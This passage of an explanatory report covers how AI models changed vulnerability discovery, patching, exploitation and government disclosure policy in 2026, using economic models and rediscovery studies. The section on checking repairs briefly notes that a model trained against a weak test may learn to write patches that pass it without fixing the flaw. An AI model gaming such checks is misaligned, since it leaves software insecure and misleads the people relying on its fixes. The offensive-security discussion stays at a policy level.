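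Flaws that cause no crash are harder to check in this way. In May 2026, Google's researchers uncovered a criminal group's zero-day exploit for a popular web-based tool that administrators use to manage computers. According to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), the exploit let someone with a valid password skip the second step of the login. It worked because a developer had built in an assumption about whom to trust that contradicted the tool's login rules.

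Google's researchers linked the exploit to AI because of how its code was written, and worked with the vendor to disclose the flaw before the group could carry out its planned mass attack. AI can evidently help with flaws of this kind, though they are harder to check. Anthropic's public list also includes several such flaws, including one that lets an attacker become an administrator of the chat program Rocket.Chat without logging in.

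### Whether a computer can check a repair

Checking a patch is harder than confirming a flaw. A single crashing input proves that a flaw exists, but a patch is correct only if no harmful input still works and the program still does everything else it should, and nobody can test every input. If the test for the invented image library from earlier used one doctored picture, a bad patch could pass by rejecting pictures of exactly that size. A model trained against such a test may learn to write patches that pass it without fixing the mistake.

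The AI Cyber Challenge reduced this problem by testing each patch against the crashing inputs from all seven teams. The patched program also had to keep working. Some teams added their own checks. Three had a language model judge the patches, and two briefly fuzzed the patched program to see if it would still crash.

Zhang and colleagues tested two simple AI agents on the same 63 flaws. Both agents used a model from early 2025 and received an input that triggered each flaw, so they only had to write the patch. One produced valid patches for 33 flaws and the other for 31. Because a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong, two reviewers also read the patches. The review took two person-weeks, while running the agents cost less than $350.

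AI can still repair many flaws. The contestants fixed 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found, and DARPA saw signs that finding a flaw helps a system to fix it. They did less well on the 18 real flaws, producing 11 patches for those in Java programs and none for the six in C programs. The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can also introduce new security risks. Automatic checks help train AI to repair software, but passing them is weaker evidence that a patch is good than a crash is that a flaw exists.

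### What changed in the public record

By late summer 2026, the effect was visible in the number of published flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), released on 30 September, found that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws, and which types they find. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, in *Google*).

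Disclosures doubled in less than a year, while exploitation grew much more slowly. Google attributes the increase in exploitation mainly to attackers quickly turning dangerous flaws into working attacks, not to a surge in new zero-days. Its researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and published descriptions of flaws than to search for new ones.

*AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the analysis also found AI-discovered flaws more likely than others to allow *remote code execution*. This lets an attacker remotely run commands on someone else's machine, which is often the most useful thing a flaw can offer. However, the difference may come partly from the people who use the models. Glasswing's partners search critical software, and Anthropic reports the most serious findings first, so dangerous flaws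 would be overrepresented among published AI finds even if the models were no better at finding them.

So far, attackers don't seem to prefer flaws found by AI. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on flaws, found that AI-discovered flaws were no more or less likely than others to be exploited in the first half of 2026, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* gives the share of AI-discovered flaws that were exploited as about 1 per cent. A flaw that allows remote code execution can still be of little use to attackers, for example if few people run the program or if users install the patch in time.

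### Severity, publication and use

Severity ratings can exaggerate how productive a search was. By May 2026, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6 per cent as real flaws but only 62.4 per cent as high or critical. KIberblick cites a later comparison in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Mythos Preview may still judge severity better than earlier models, as Epoch AI believes, but its ratings cannot replace a maintainer's.

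The difference can be greater when nobody reviews the findings first. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity looked at 34 published reports that curl had received from Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects. Curl's maintainers had judged that 19 were not security flaws and six were low severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine. As with the earlier search, these results are weak evidence about an average project, because serious flaws are unusually hard to find in curl.

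Severity ratings can also be too low, because each flaw is usually rated separately. Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks both reported that Mythos Preview combined several minor flaws into a serious exploit. A maintainer could correctly rate each of three flaws as low and still leave an attacker able to break in by combining them.

Garrity's main criticism is that attackers have exploited few of the flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding. By 9 November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 442 such flaws in the public catalogue, about 0.5 per cent of all flaws published that year. Attackers had exploited two of them, one in the publishing system Ghost and the other in the file-sharing program Rejetto HTTP File Server. Garrity concludes that the warnings about Mythos Preview do not match the evidence.

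The low number shows that these finds have not led to a wave of attacks. But one would expect a low number if the project were working, since its purpose is to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers use them. The number is also weak evidence of what the model could do for an attacker, who would choose flaws for their usefulness and would not report them.

Attackers left most serious flaws unused before AI as well. Chauvin compares about 4,000 flaws rated critical in 2025 with the roughly 240 that the American government's cybersecurity agency added to its list of exploited flaws that year, and argues that attackers lacked the time to write exploits for the rest. If that is right, AI that writes exploits could make many more flaws dangerous. But the estimate assumes that flaws rated critical are worth exploiting, and the evidence on inflated ratings gives some reason to doubt this.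 If many of the 4,000 were never useful to attackers, faster exploit-writing would change less.

Counts of exploited flaws vary by source. VulnCheck identified nearly 500 in the first half of 2026, while Google counted 141 over eight months. Neither count includes flaws whose exploitation went unnoticed. Google's also covers only flaws that were both published and exploited in that period, which may explain part of the difference.

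None of these figures include flaws that states find and keep secret. An intelligence service can run a capable model on the same open-source code as Anthropic, but it has no reason to publish what it finds. The criminal group's zero-day became public only because Google discovered it before the attack, and an intelligence service that uses an exploit against only a few targets is harder to catch. The published finds therefore show that AI can find many flaws, but not how many of those flaws attackers already have.

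## Whether defenders can run attackers out of flaws

If defenders found and fixed nearly all the flaws in their software, attackers would have few left to exploit, however many they had found. Most security specialists long considered this unrealistic. Browser makers instead tried to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with almost unlimited budgets could afford them, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026). After the AI search that led to 271 fixes in one version of Firefox, Mozilla now argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all.

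The argument has four premises: a program contains a limited number of flaws, AI can search nearly all code, defenders fix what they find, and new code adds few flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders, provided they can get patches to users quickly. But even if all four premises hold, defenders' position may worsen before it improves.

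### Why more searching helps attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe showed this with a simple model in 2019. A defender's software contains N flaws, and both sides search it at random. A is the attacker's effort and D the defender's, in units that each find one flaw on average. Success, S, is the number of zero-days the attacker ends up with, meaning flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not. Then

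E[S] = min{N, A} × (N − min{N, D}) ÷ N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed N. The rest is the chance that the defender has missed a given one of them. If there are ten flaws and each side puts in two units of effort, the attacker can expect 2 × 8/10 = 1.6 zero-days. At five units each the number rises to 2.5, at nine it falls to 0.9, and at ten it is zero.

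The effort an attacker needs to find a single zero-day follows a similar pattern. An attacker needs two units of effort to expect one zero-day if the defender has found five of the ten flaws. If the defender has found nine, the attacker needs ten units, which is enough to find every flaw in the software. If the defender has found more than nine, the attacker can't expect a zero-day with any amount of effort.

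When both sides have found few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the defender's work hardly affects the attacker. Later, the defender has found so many that few remain that only the attacker knows about. *Saturation* is the point at which defenders have found nearly all the flaws that attackers could find. A better tool has the same effect as more searching, so AI that improves both sides' searches equally should help attackers at first and defenders later.

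The benefit can come late, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a system has N = 1,000 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share x of them. Attackers find N·x flaws, and defenders miss a share 1 − x of those, which leaves attackers with N·x·(1 − x) flaws.

| Share that each side finds | Flaws attackers find | Flaws only attackers have |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | about 10 |
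| 10% | 100 | 90 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 |
| 90% | 900 | 90 |
| 99% | 990 | about 10 |
| 99.9% | 999 | about 1 |

If attackers improve equally, defenders who go from finding 1 per cent of the flaws to finding half of them face 25 times as many zero-days as before. The number returns to its starting level only when both sides find 99 per cent of the flaws. Attackers then still have about ten zero-days, and they may need only one. The expected number falls below one only when both sides find about 99.9 per cent, and even then there is a 63 per cent chance that attackers have at least one. To bring that chance below 5 per cent, the share found would have to reach about 99.995 per cent.

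One reason to be less pessimistic is that attackers often need more than one flaw. Firefox runs each website in its own sandbox, a closed-off part of the program, so an attacker usually needs one flaw in the code that displays the page and another in the sandbox. If each layer had 1,000 flaws and x were 0.999, the chance that attackers had a flaw in both would be about 40 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for a single layer. Willison notes that Firefox's existing protections blocked many of the attacks AI attempted during Mozilla's search.

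The other is that defenders may be able to search first. If they have found 99 per cent of the flaws while attackers have found only 10 per cent, attackers can expect to keep just one. This is the argument for giving defenders early access to a new model, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume in their model that attackers and defenders find flaws independently of each other, that each unit of effort uncovers as many flaws as the last until none remain, and that nobody adds new flaws. They report that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to the first two assumptions, and that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws. New flaws are a more serious problem, because defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers add them.

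### How much of the code AI has searched

Chauvin explains the same pattern by how thoroughly each side searches for flaws. Until recently, skilled people were scarce, so attackers and defenders each examined only a small part of the world's code. This *sparse* search, as Chauvin calls it, favours attackers, who can keep using any flaw they find unless defenders find it too. In *dense* search, defenders cover so much of the code that attackers have few flaws left to use.

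Fuzzing never got defenders that far. Someone has to connect the fuzzer to each part of a program, and many important projects have done this for only a small part of their code, even on OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. The service also publishes which code its fuzzers reach, so attackers know where else to look. An AI agent needs much less preparation, and Chauvin thinks this makes dense search possible for the first time.

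Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, has found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe flaws in the code that people have reviewed with it. The guess rests partly on the observation that nobody had searched most of these projects for flaws before, so the model had many easy ones to find. Chauvin also thinks severe flaws are usually easy to spot for someone who reads the right code looking for them. The exceptions include flaws that depend on the exact timing of events and weaknesses in the design of cryptographic protocols. If the guess is right, no future model will find as many old flaws in this code as Mythos Preview did.

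Even so, defenders would be far from saturation. In the illustration, attackers who had independently found the same share of flaws, 70 to 80 per cent, would keep between 160 and 210 of the 1,000. That is fewer than the peak of 250, but many times more than at the start. The estimate also covers only the projects that people have reviewed, and defenders may have found very little in the rest of the world's software.

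AI can at least search much of that software, including programs whose source code is secret. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on twelve components of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The models had the compiled programs that computers run, but not the code that Microsoft's programmers wrote or any hint of where to look. They found flaws in all twelve, including 146 that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later. The researchers counted any crash caused by a mistake in the component, so some of these flaws may be of little use to an attacker.

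Attackers can search compiled programs in the same way, though probably not as well as the vendor, which has the source code and the names that programmers gave to parts of it. When the researchers withheld those names, one of the models found 37 per cent fewer flaws.

### Whether finding flaws uses them up

A fixed piece of software can contain only so many flaws, but if there are enough of them, defenders could keep finding flaws for years without making the next one any harder for attackers to find. Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005) that this might be happening. If the flaws were running out, people should find fewer new ones in a given version of a program as it aged. Rescorla checked this for versions of Windows, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, and found no clear decline.

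Rescorla also pooled 1,391 flaws from many programs in a way that would exaggerate any decline. Even so, the results implied that finding half of the flaws would take roughly two and a half to three and a half years. If the supply hardly shrinks, publishing a flaw mostly alerts attackers to something they would not have found. Rescorla therefore suggested putting less effort into finding flaws and more into installing patches and recovering from attacks.

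A year later, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, found evidence that the supply of flaws can shrink. They studied OpenBSD because its developers were known for taking security seriously and had kept a record of every change to the code. For each reported flaw, they worked out when it had entered the code. Of the flaws already there at the start of the seven and a half years they studied, 58 were reported in the first half and 28 in the second. They used a statistical model to estimate that people had found 67.6 per cent of these older flaws by the end.

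The study could not measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so part of the decline could reflect fading interest. It also confirmed that progress was slow. Even among the older flaws that people reported, it took at least 2.6 years to find half.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study of OpenBSD to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They found that known flaws per line of code fell in both programs, but warned that recent versions could look safer than they were because people had not yet had time to find all their flaws.

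The AI searches of 2026 showed how much these methods could miss. The 27-year-old flaw that Anthropic's researchers described in April had been in OpenBSD for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. According to Willison, Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs in Firefox each month in 2025, but 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April. The bugs that AI found included one that was 20 years old. The steady numbers of 2025 therefore reflected how fast people could find flaws rather than how many were left. Estimates like Ozment and Schechter's may likewise cover only the flaws that people could find with the tools of the time.

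The same mistake is possible with AI. In the Windows experiment, two models almost stopped finding new flaws in the last third of their budgets. Grok 4.7 found one and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found two. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 43 in the last third of its budget, up from 22 in the middle third. Someone using only the first two models might have wrongly concluded that few flaws remained.

A search of the Linux kernel also kept finding more flaws. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*, from the security company ESET, describes work by Yan Shoshitaishvili and undergraduates at Arizona State University. Mythos Preview had reportedly found 479 flaws. Using OpenAI models that predate it, the team found about 300, then about 600 after organising the models' work better. Training the models on the properties of known flaws raised the total to about 1,000, more than the team could report. This is hard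 to reconcile with the idea that Mythos Preview had found most of the kernel's flaws. Chauvin's estimate may still be right, since it covers only severe flaws and many of the 1,000 may be minor.

Mozilla doubts that each new generation of models will find deeper flaws that earlier ones could not have recognised. It had not seen AI find any flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, and it points out that programmers build browsers in separate parts so that people can understand them. A model may instead find flaws that other models could have recognised but missed, and Kim and colleagues found some support for this. In 77 of 110 cases where a model found a previously unknown flaw, another model had already inspected the same piece of code and never reported a flaw in it. This suggests that both defenders and attackers can find many more flaws by searching the same code again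 with different models.

### The flaws in new code

Programmers add flaws while defenders remove them. Shi and colleagues found that OpenBSD and Firefox became safer mainly because developers fixed old code. The number of flaws in each batch of new code varied widely and did not reliably fall.

AI could make this better or worse. In 2021, Hammond Pearce and colleagues at New York University gave 89 tasks to GitHub's Copilot, an early AI programming assistant. About 40 per cent of the 1,689 programs it wrote had security flaws. The researchers had chosen tasks where well-known mistakes were likely, and today's models are much more capable, so the figure is a poor guide to how many flaws AI now adds to ordinary software. AI also lets people produce far more code, so the total number of flaws can rise even if each line is less likely to contain one.

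Suppose, again with invented numbers, that programmers add 200 flaws a year to a system and defenders fix half of the existing flaws each year. The number of flaws will settle at 400, because defenders then fix as many each year as programmers add. If AI doubles the number of new flaws to 400 a year but lets defenders fix 80 per cent of existing flaws each year, the number settles at 500, so the system ends up with more flaws even though its defenders have become much better at finding and fixing them.

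Developers can avoid this by searching new code before they release it. If they caught nine in ten of the 400 new flaws then, only 40 a year would reach users and the number would settle at 50. Searching before release also avoids giving attackers the kind of clue they get from a patch for old software. Chauvin expects these searches to make new code largely free of flaws. That seems plausible for companies that search every change, but many programmers may not bother, particularly for small programs they write quickly with AI.

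Mozilla expects to find all the flaws in Firefox, partly because people can understand how the browser works. But it also worries that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to follow. Flaws could then become harder to find at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

### Software that nobody fixes

Large companies have so far kept up with fixing the flaws they discover. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared American companies that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese technology companies that Anthropic's rules excluded. Relative to the Chinese companies, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they took no longer than before to fix them. Open-source projects have had more trouble keeping up, and Anthropic knows of fixes for only a small share of the findings it has reported to them.

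Mosk also found that, for companies with access, the probability that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when it was disclosed fell by about 70 per cent relative to the Chinese companies. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so a large part of the fall must come from the growing number of disclosed flaws that nobody was exploiting. Mosk takes this as a sign that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did. This is good news about future attacks, but it does not yet show that attackers are running out of flaws, because most of what defenders find in sparse search is also unknown to attackers.

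Attackers may also move to software that defenders have searched less, for example when a well-known browser becomes harder to break into. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, have already made this move. Those who had worked only on the code of companies with access reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

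Some of the software attackers can target will never get a patch. Chauvin notes that many internet-connected devices and industrial machines rarely receive updates. Some have no way to install one, some contain hardware that the software's developers no longer support, and some run programs that their developers have abandoned. If a device never gets patched, attackers can use a flaw even after defenders have found it, so the factor 1 − x drops out of the formula. Attackers can use all N·x flaws they find, and better searching helps only them. When the device shares code with newer products, attackers can even learn where to look from the patches for those products.

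Saturation will therefore come to different software at different times, if it comes at all. A browser that updates itself could get close to it while an abandoned camera, built partly from the same code, becomes easier to attack every year. Replacing such devices or taking them offline would protect their owners, but better flaw-finding does neither.

### Earlier alarms about automated tools

People have feared before that automation would help attackers find more flaws than defenders could fix. In April 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned the computers on a network for well-known weaknesses. Critics warned that it would let people with little skill break into computers all over the world, and some newspapers compared its release to handing out weapons.

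The expected wave of break-ins did not come. Administrators scanned their own networks with SATAN, other programmers released tools that detected its scans, and scanners of this kind became ordinary security products. But when Farmer scanned about 1,700 prominent websites in late 1996, including those of banks and newspapers, more than 60 per cent still had serious problems. Many of the owners could have found these with a free tool. SATAN checked only for known weaknesses, so its history is better evidence about whether people fix easily found flaws than about whether the supply of new flaws can run out.

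Fuzzing, which helped attackers before defenders adopted it widely, is a closer comparison because it finds new flaws. In 2016, Google started OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source software. By Google's count, it had helped find and fix more than 13,000 flaws in about 1,000 projects by May 2025. Defenders were still far from finding every flaw, since AI went on to find thousands more in open-source software, some of them in projects that people had fuzzed for years.

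In August 2016, DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven machines attacked and repaired software without human help. The winner, Mayhem, earned its makers $2 million. Some observers expected machines like it to start breaking into real computers faster than people could respond, while others hoped they would soon repair software on their own. For years neither happened on a large scale. The contest used specially written programs on a simplified operating system, and real software was much harder. Mayhem came last in a contest against human teams later that week.

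The fears of 1995 and 2016 were premature partly because the tools were too limited to replace skilled attackers. AI can now find and exploit flaws in real software, so that is no longer a reason for calm. The history of fuzzing is more encouraging. Defenders gained most from it after Google paid to run it continuously on other people's code and maintainers fixed the flaws it found.

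## Secret flaws and the chance that the other side finds them too

Someone who finds a flaw and keeps it secret knows of a danger that the software's other users do not. In the invented case of the image library, the intelligence service kept its flaw secret for fourteen months before a researcher also found it. During that time the service could break into phones abroad. But phones and hospital scanners in its own country had the same flaw, and the service could not get them fixed without losing its exploit.

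The service also did not know whether a rival service was using the same flaw. A flaw is information, so any number of people can hold the same one without noticing each other. Whether it makes sense to keep a flaw secret therefore depends heavily on *rediscovery*, which is when a second party finds the same flaw independently. If a defender rediscovers the flaw, the holder usually loses the exploit. If a rival does, the exploit still works, but the holder's own people are now in danger and the holder may never find out.

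### Measuring rediscovery

RAND came closest to studying a real stockpile. A private research group, which the study calls BUSBY, supplied data on 207 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, and RAND checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. Over the whole period, about 40 per cent had. RAND also estimated losses over shorter periods, assuming that the owner regularly discards exploits whose flaws have become public. The owner would lose 5.76 per cent of the stock in a typical year and 0.87 per cent in a typical 90 days.

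The same data can support a figure higher than 5.76 per cent a year. Assuming a constant risk, RAND estimated that exploits last 6.9 years on average, which implies a loss of about 13.5 per cent a year. It also estimated that a quarter of them last no more than 18 months, whereas an owner who lost 5.76 per cent a year would take almost five years to lose a quarter. The figures differ partly because 5.76 per cent is the median of yearly rates that varied widely. RAND also calculated lifetimes from only 127 of the exploits, leaving out those whose dates or fate were unclear. The journalist Hanno Böck doubts the data altogether, because RAND reveals so little about where they came from.

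*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public records to count how many flaws in four open-source projects had reports from at least two different parties. It included only flaws of high or critical severity, except in OpenSSL, an encryption library, where it also included medium ones.

| Software | Period | Flaws | With more than one finder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
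| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

This method misses many rediscoveries, since hardly anyone reports a flaw that is already public. Records of flaws found before publication can also be incomplete. In 2014 a Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher. The method can also overcount independent rediscoveries, because when a well-known researcher finds flaws in a neglected program, others start looking there, so their finds are not fully independent.

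The paper's first version, from July 2017, gave higher rediscovery rates because it included duplicates that Google's own fuzzers had generated. In that version, Herr and colleagues also suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws that the American government had kept secret and others had rediscovered. They removed this estimate from the revision because outsiders don't know what kinds of flaws the government keeps.

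*The Wolves of Vuln Street*, a 2015 talk by Moussouris and Siegel, provides a third pair of figures, from a simulation of the zero-day market in which attackers and defenders search the same code. The two sides' finds overlapped by 9 per cent in young software and by 0.8 per cent in software already searched thoroughly. These percentages depend on the model's inputs, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. Everyone finds the easy flaws in a new program, and once those are gone, different searchers find different hard ones.

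The measured rates differ mainly because the researchers compared different groups. RAND took one expert team's flaws, chosen because they made good exploits, and checked whether the public had found them. Herr and colleagues checked whether any two of the many people searching popular programs had found the same flaw, which is more likely because more people are searching. Their sample probably also contained flaws that were easier to find. They cite figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes rewarding people who find flaws, showing duplicates for 16.9 per cent of the most severe flaws and 28.1 per cent of those one grade lower.

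Neither study measured how often rival governments secretly hold the same flaw, which is what a government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret would most like to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about RAND's figures, and RAND's Lillian Ablon has said that comparing several private collections would be ideal. Governments are unlikely to provide them. Even a low rate would matter for a large stockpile. If a service holds 50 flaws and a rival has an independent 6 per cent chance of finding each one within a year, the rival has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one in that time.

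### How AI changes the overlap

Chauvin expects attackers and defenders who search the same code with the same AI model to find many of the same flaws, and considers this good for defence. *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, an account of the 2015 market model by the company HackerOne, had already made a similar argument about tools in general. Defenders gain most from finding the flaws that attackers already know about, and the model's results suggested that better tools find those flaws more efficiently than more people do.

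An example with invented numbers shows how much the overlap matters. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws.

| Situation | Attackers find | Defenders find | Only attackers have |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two searches are independent | 100 | 100 | about 90 |
| Both use the same model, and 80 finds coincide | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Defenders' better model finds everything attackers find, and more | 100 | 200 | 0 |
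| Attackers' better model finds everything defenders find, and more | 200 | 100 | 100 |

When attackers and defenders search equally with the same model, most of the resulting harm to defenders disappears long before saturation. But this protection requires defenders to have a model at least as good as the attackers' and to use it on the same code.

The best evidence that people using AI find the same flaws comes from the Linux kernel. In April 2026 Willison quoted Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's security reports, as saying that reports had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day, and that most were now correct. Tarreau said duplicates, which had never happened before, were arriving daily, some perhaps from people using slightly different tools. A month later Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" on the private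 security list, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*.

More reports would produce more duplicates even if everyone searched at random, because twenty times as many reports contain about 400 times as many pairs that could match. But according to the kernel's new documentation, quoted in *Linux Kernel Adds Documentation What Qualifies as Security Bug, Responsible AI*, several researchers often report the same AI-found bug on the same day. Chance does not easily explain that. If people picked ten flaws a day at random from a pool of 1,000, two of that day's reports would match only about once in three weeks. It is more likely that similar tools lead people to the same flaws.

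Nobody seems to have measured what share of the flaws found by one AI is also found by another. It is clearly well below 100 per cent, since models in the Windows experiment often missed flaws that others found in the same code. Attackers can also avoid the overlap by searching code that defenders' AI has not covered, just as they already look for code that nobody fuzzes.

The kernel's maintainers now say in their documentation that anyone who finds a bug with the help of AI must treat it as public, but should not publish the code that triggers it. Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026) gives the reasoning that keeping a flaw secret achieves little if several people can find it with common tools. This makes sense for a flaw that any popular model finds in an afternoon, but it is riskier for one that took an unusual model or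 an expensive search to find, because attackers could first learn of it from the public report.

Other projects have considered ending embargoes for flaws that AI found. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to an open-source security mailing list, Stanley (2026) describes being tempted to do this and to assume that others can easily find any such flaw. Stanley also worries that AI companies train their models on what researchers type in, which could help later users find the same flaw. The message gives no example of this, but Stanley suggests not using AI to write patches during an embargo.

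The working life of secret Linux exploits is probably getting shorter. TechSpot (2026) reports that a kernel release now fixes nearly 2,000 security flaws, compared with about 500 for several years before. Any of those fixes may disable an exploit that someone was keeping secret, even if the person who reported the flaw didn't know about the exploit. RAND's figures for how long exploits last come from a period when people found flaws far more slowly, so they are a poor guide to software that many people now search for flaws with AI.

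A state with a better model than anyone else could still find flaws that stay secret, at least until defenders get a model as good. That could take only months, since open-weight models have followed closely behind the best closed ones. Flaws may stay secret much longer in software that few people search, such as a single factory's control system.

### Two games about keeping a flaw

*Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) uses game theory to model what states would do with the flaws they find. In the first game, two states use the same software. One finds a flaw and either stockpiles it or discloses it, in which case the maker fixes it at once for everybody. If the first state stockpiles the flaw, the other may rediscover it and face the same choice, and neither state knows whether it was first.

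A payoff of 1 equals the advantage of being the only country that knows about the flaw. δ is the harm that criminals and others do to each country's public while the flaw stays open.

| Outcome | State A's payoff | State B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Either state discloses the flaw | 0 | 0 |
| Only A finds it, and keeps it | 1 − δ | −1 − δ |
| Both find it and keep it | −δ | −δ |

Moore and colleagues looked for pairs of choices that neither state would want to change on its own. Both states disclosing is such a pair only in the extreme case where δ is 1. If B always discloses, A can safely keep secret any flaw it finds. Either B never finds the flaw and A has an advantage, or B finds it and has it fixed, which leaves A no worse off than if it had disclosed the flaw itself.

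How much public harm the states will accept depends on the chance of rediscovery, r. For two equally skilled states, the payoffs imply that both keep their flaws as long as

δ ≤ (1 − r) ÷ (1 + r)

At a rediscovery rate r of 0.1, close to the measured rates, both states keep their flaws secret until the public harm exceeds 82 per cent of the value of having a flaw to oneself. This limit falls to 33 per cent when r is 0.5 and to 5 per cent when r is 0.9. Above the limit, one state discloses and the other still keeps its flaws secret. If AI makes rediscovery much more likely, at least one state would have reason to disclose at far lower levels of harm. AI could also lower the value of a secret flaw by making replacements easy to find. This would favour disclosure too, because the same public harm would be larger relative to that value.

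A lead in AI could make one state more skilled at finding flaws. In the original version of the game, the more skilled state is more likely both to find a flaw first and to rediscover one the other has found. Moore and colleagues find that the weaker state then discloses what it finds, because it has more to lose from flaws that stay open, while the stronger state keeps its discoveries secret.

In the second game, a state that keeps a flaw uses it to attack instead of stockpiling it. If both states have the flaw, whoever strikes first gains 1 and the other loses 1. There is no separate public harm. Mutual disclosure is again unstable. With an even chance of rediscovery, two equally skilled states both attack unless one is more than three times as likely as the other to strike first. As rediscovery becomes more likely, both states attack in fewer circumstances, because each is less likely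 to be the only one with the flaw.

These games assume that attacks always succeed, that nobody retaliates, and that there are only two players. Their most important simplification is that patches are instant. In practice, disclosure also tells attackers about the flaw while many machines still lack the fix, so it is less attractive than it is in the games. The games also assume that both states use the same software. This is reasonable for Windows or Linux, but a state that finds a flaw in equipment used only by its rival has no citizens to protect by disclosing it.

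### The American process

In the United States, several government agencies decide together whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). The White House published the VEP's rules in November 2017. A board with members from intelligence agencies and civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury considers how widely people use the software, how much damage the flaw could do, how valuable it is for spying and how likely others are to find it. According to the rules, disclosure is usually in the national interest.

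RAND's study shows how a low rediscovery rate can support either keeping a flaw secret or disclosing it. A low rate may mean that the software contains so many flaws that fixing one hardly protects anyone, or that this flaw is very hard to find. Both explanations make secrecy look reasonable. But the rate is never zero, so someone who thinks the possible damage is very large can still conclude that the government should disclose the flaw.

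Critics of the VEP object that the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and so benefits from secret flaws, also runs the process's secretariat. The rules exempt some flaws that the government obtains under agreements with sellers or foreign partners. The public learns little about the results. The first official count included the 39 flaws that agencies disclosed in 2023, but not the number they kept. Some former intelligence officers object to the process for the opposite reason, arguing that disclosing a flaw can help a target recognise past spying and that rivals do not disclose the flaws they find.

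American officials have often defended keeping a flaw secret on the grounds that "nobody but us" (NOBUS) can use it. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, explained in 2013 that an agency might leave a weakness open if exploiting it took acres of supercomputers that no rival had. The argument is strongest when the barrier is physical, such as enormous computing power or access to a particular cable, and much weaker when the barrier is skill, because AI now supplies much of the skill needed to find a flaw and write an exploit. An agency would have to consider whether someone using next year's open-weight models could find and exploit the same flaw.

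Reviewing flaws one by one may become impractical if an agency's AI finds hundreds of them. HackerOne's article argued, long before current AI, that governments should worry less about individual flaws and more about giving defenders better tools. A government that gave software makers its own search tool could help them find many of the flaws it keeps secret, without deciding whether to disclose each one. But it would also lose many of its exploits at once, which gives an intelligence agency a strong reason to resist.

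### The Chinese rule

China's government learns of software flaws from companies as well as from its own searches. Since 1 September 2021, companies that supply software or network equipment in China have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. The rule also generally forbids publishing a flaw before a patch is available, and forbids sharing an unpublished one with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

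Supporters can point out that the rule makes companies deal with flaws and lets the government warn operators of important systems. Much of it resembles an ordinary embargo. The main objection is that the state learns of a flaw before users can protect themselves. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported for the Atlantic Council in 2023 that the ministry shares reports of flaws with bodies linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule probably contributed to a rise in the use of zero-days by Chinese state hackers. That is an inference from timing, and the rise could have other causes.

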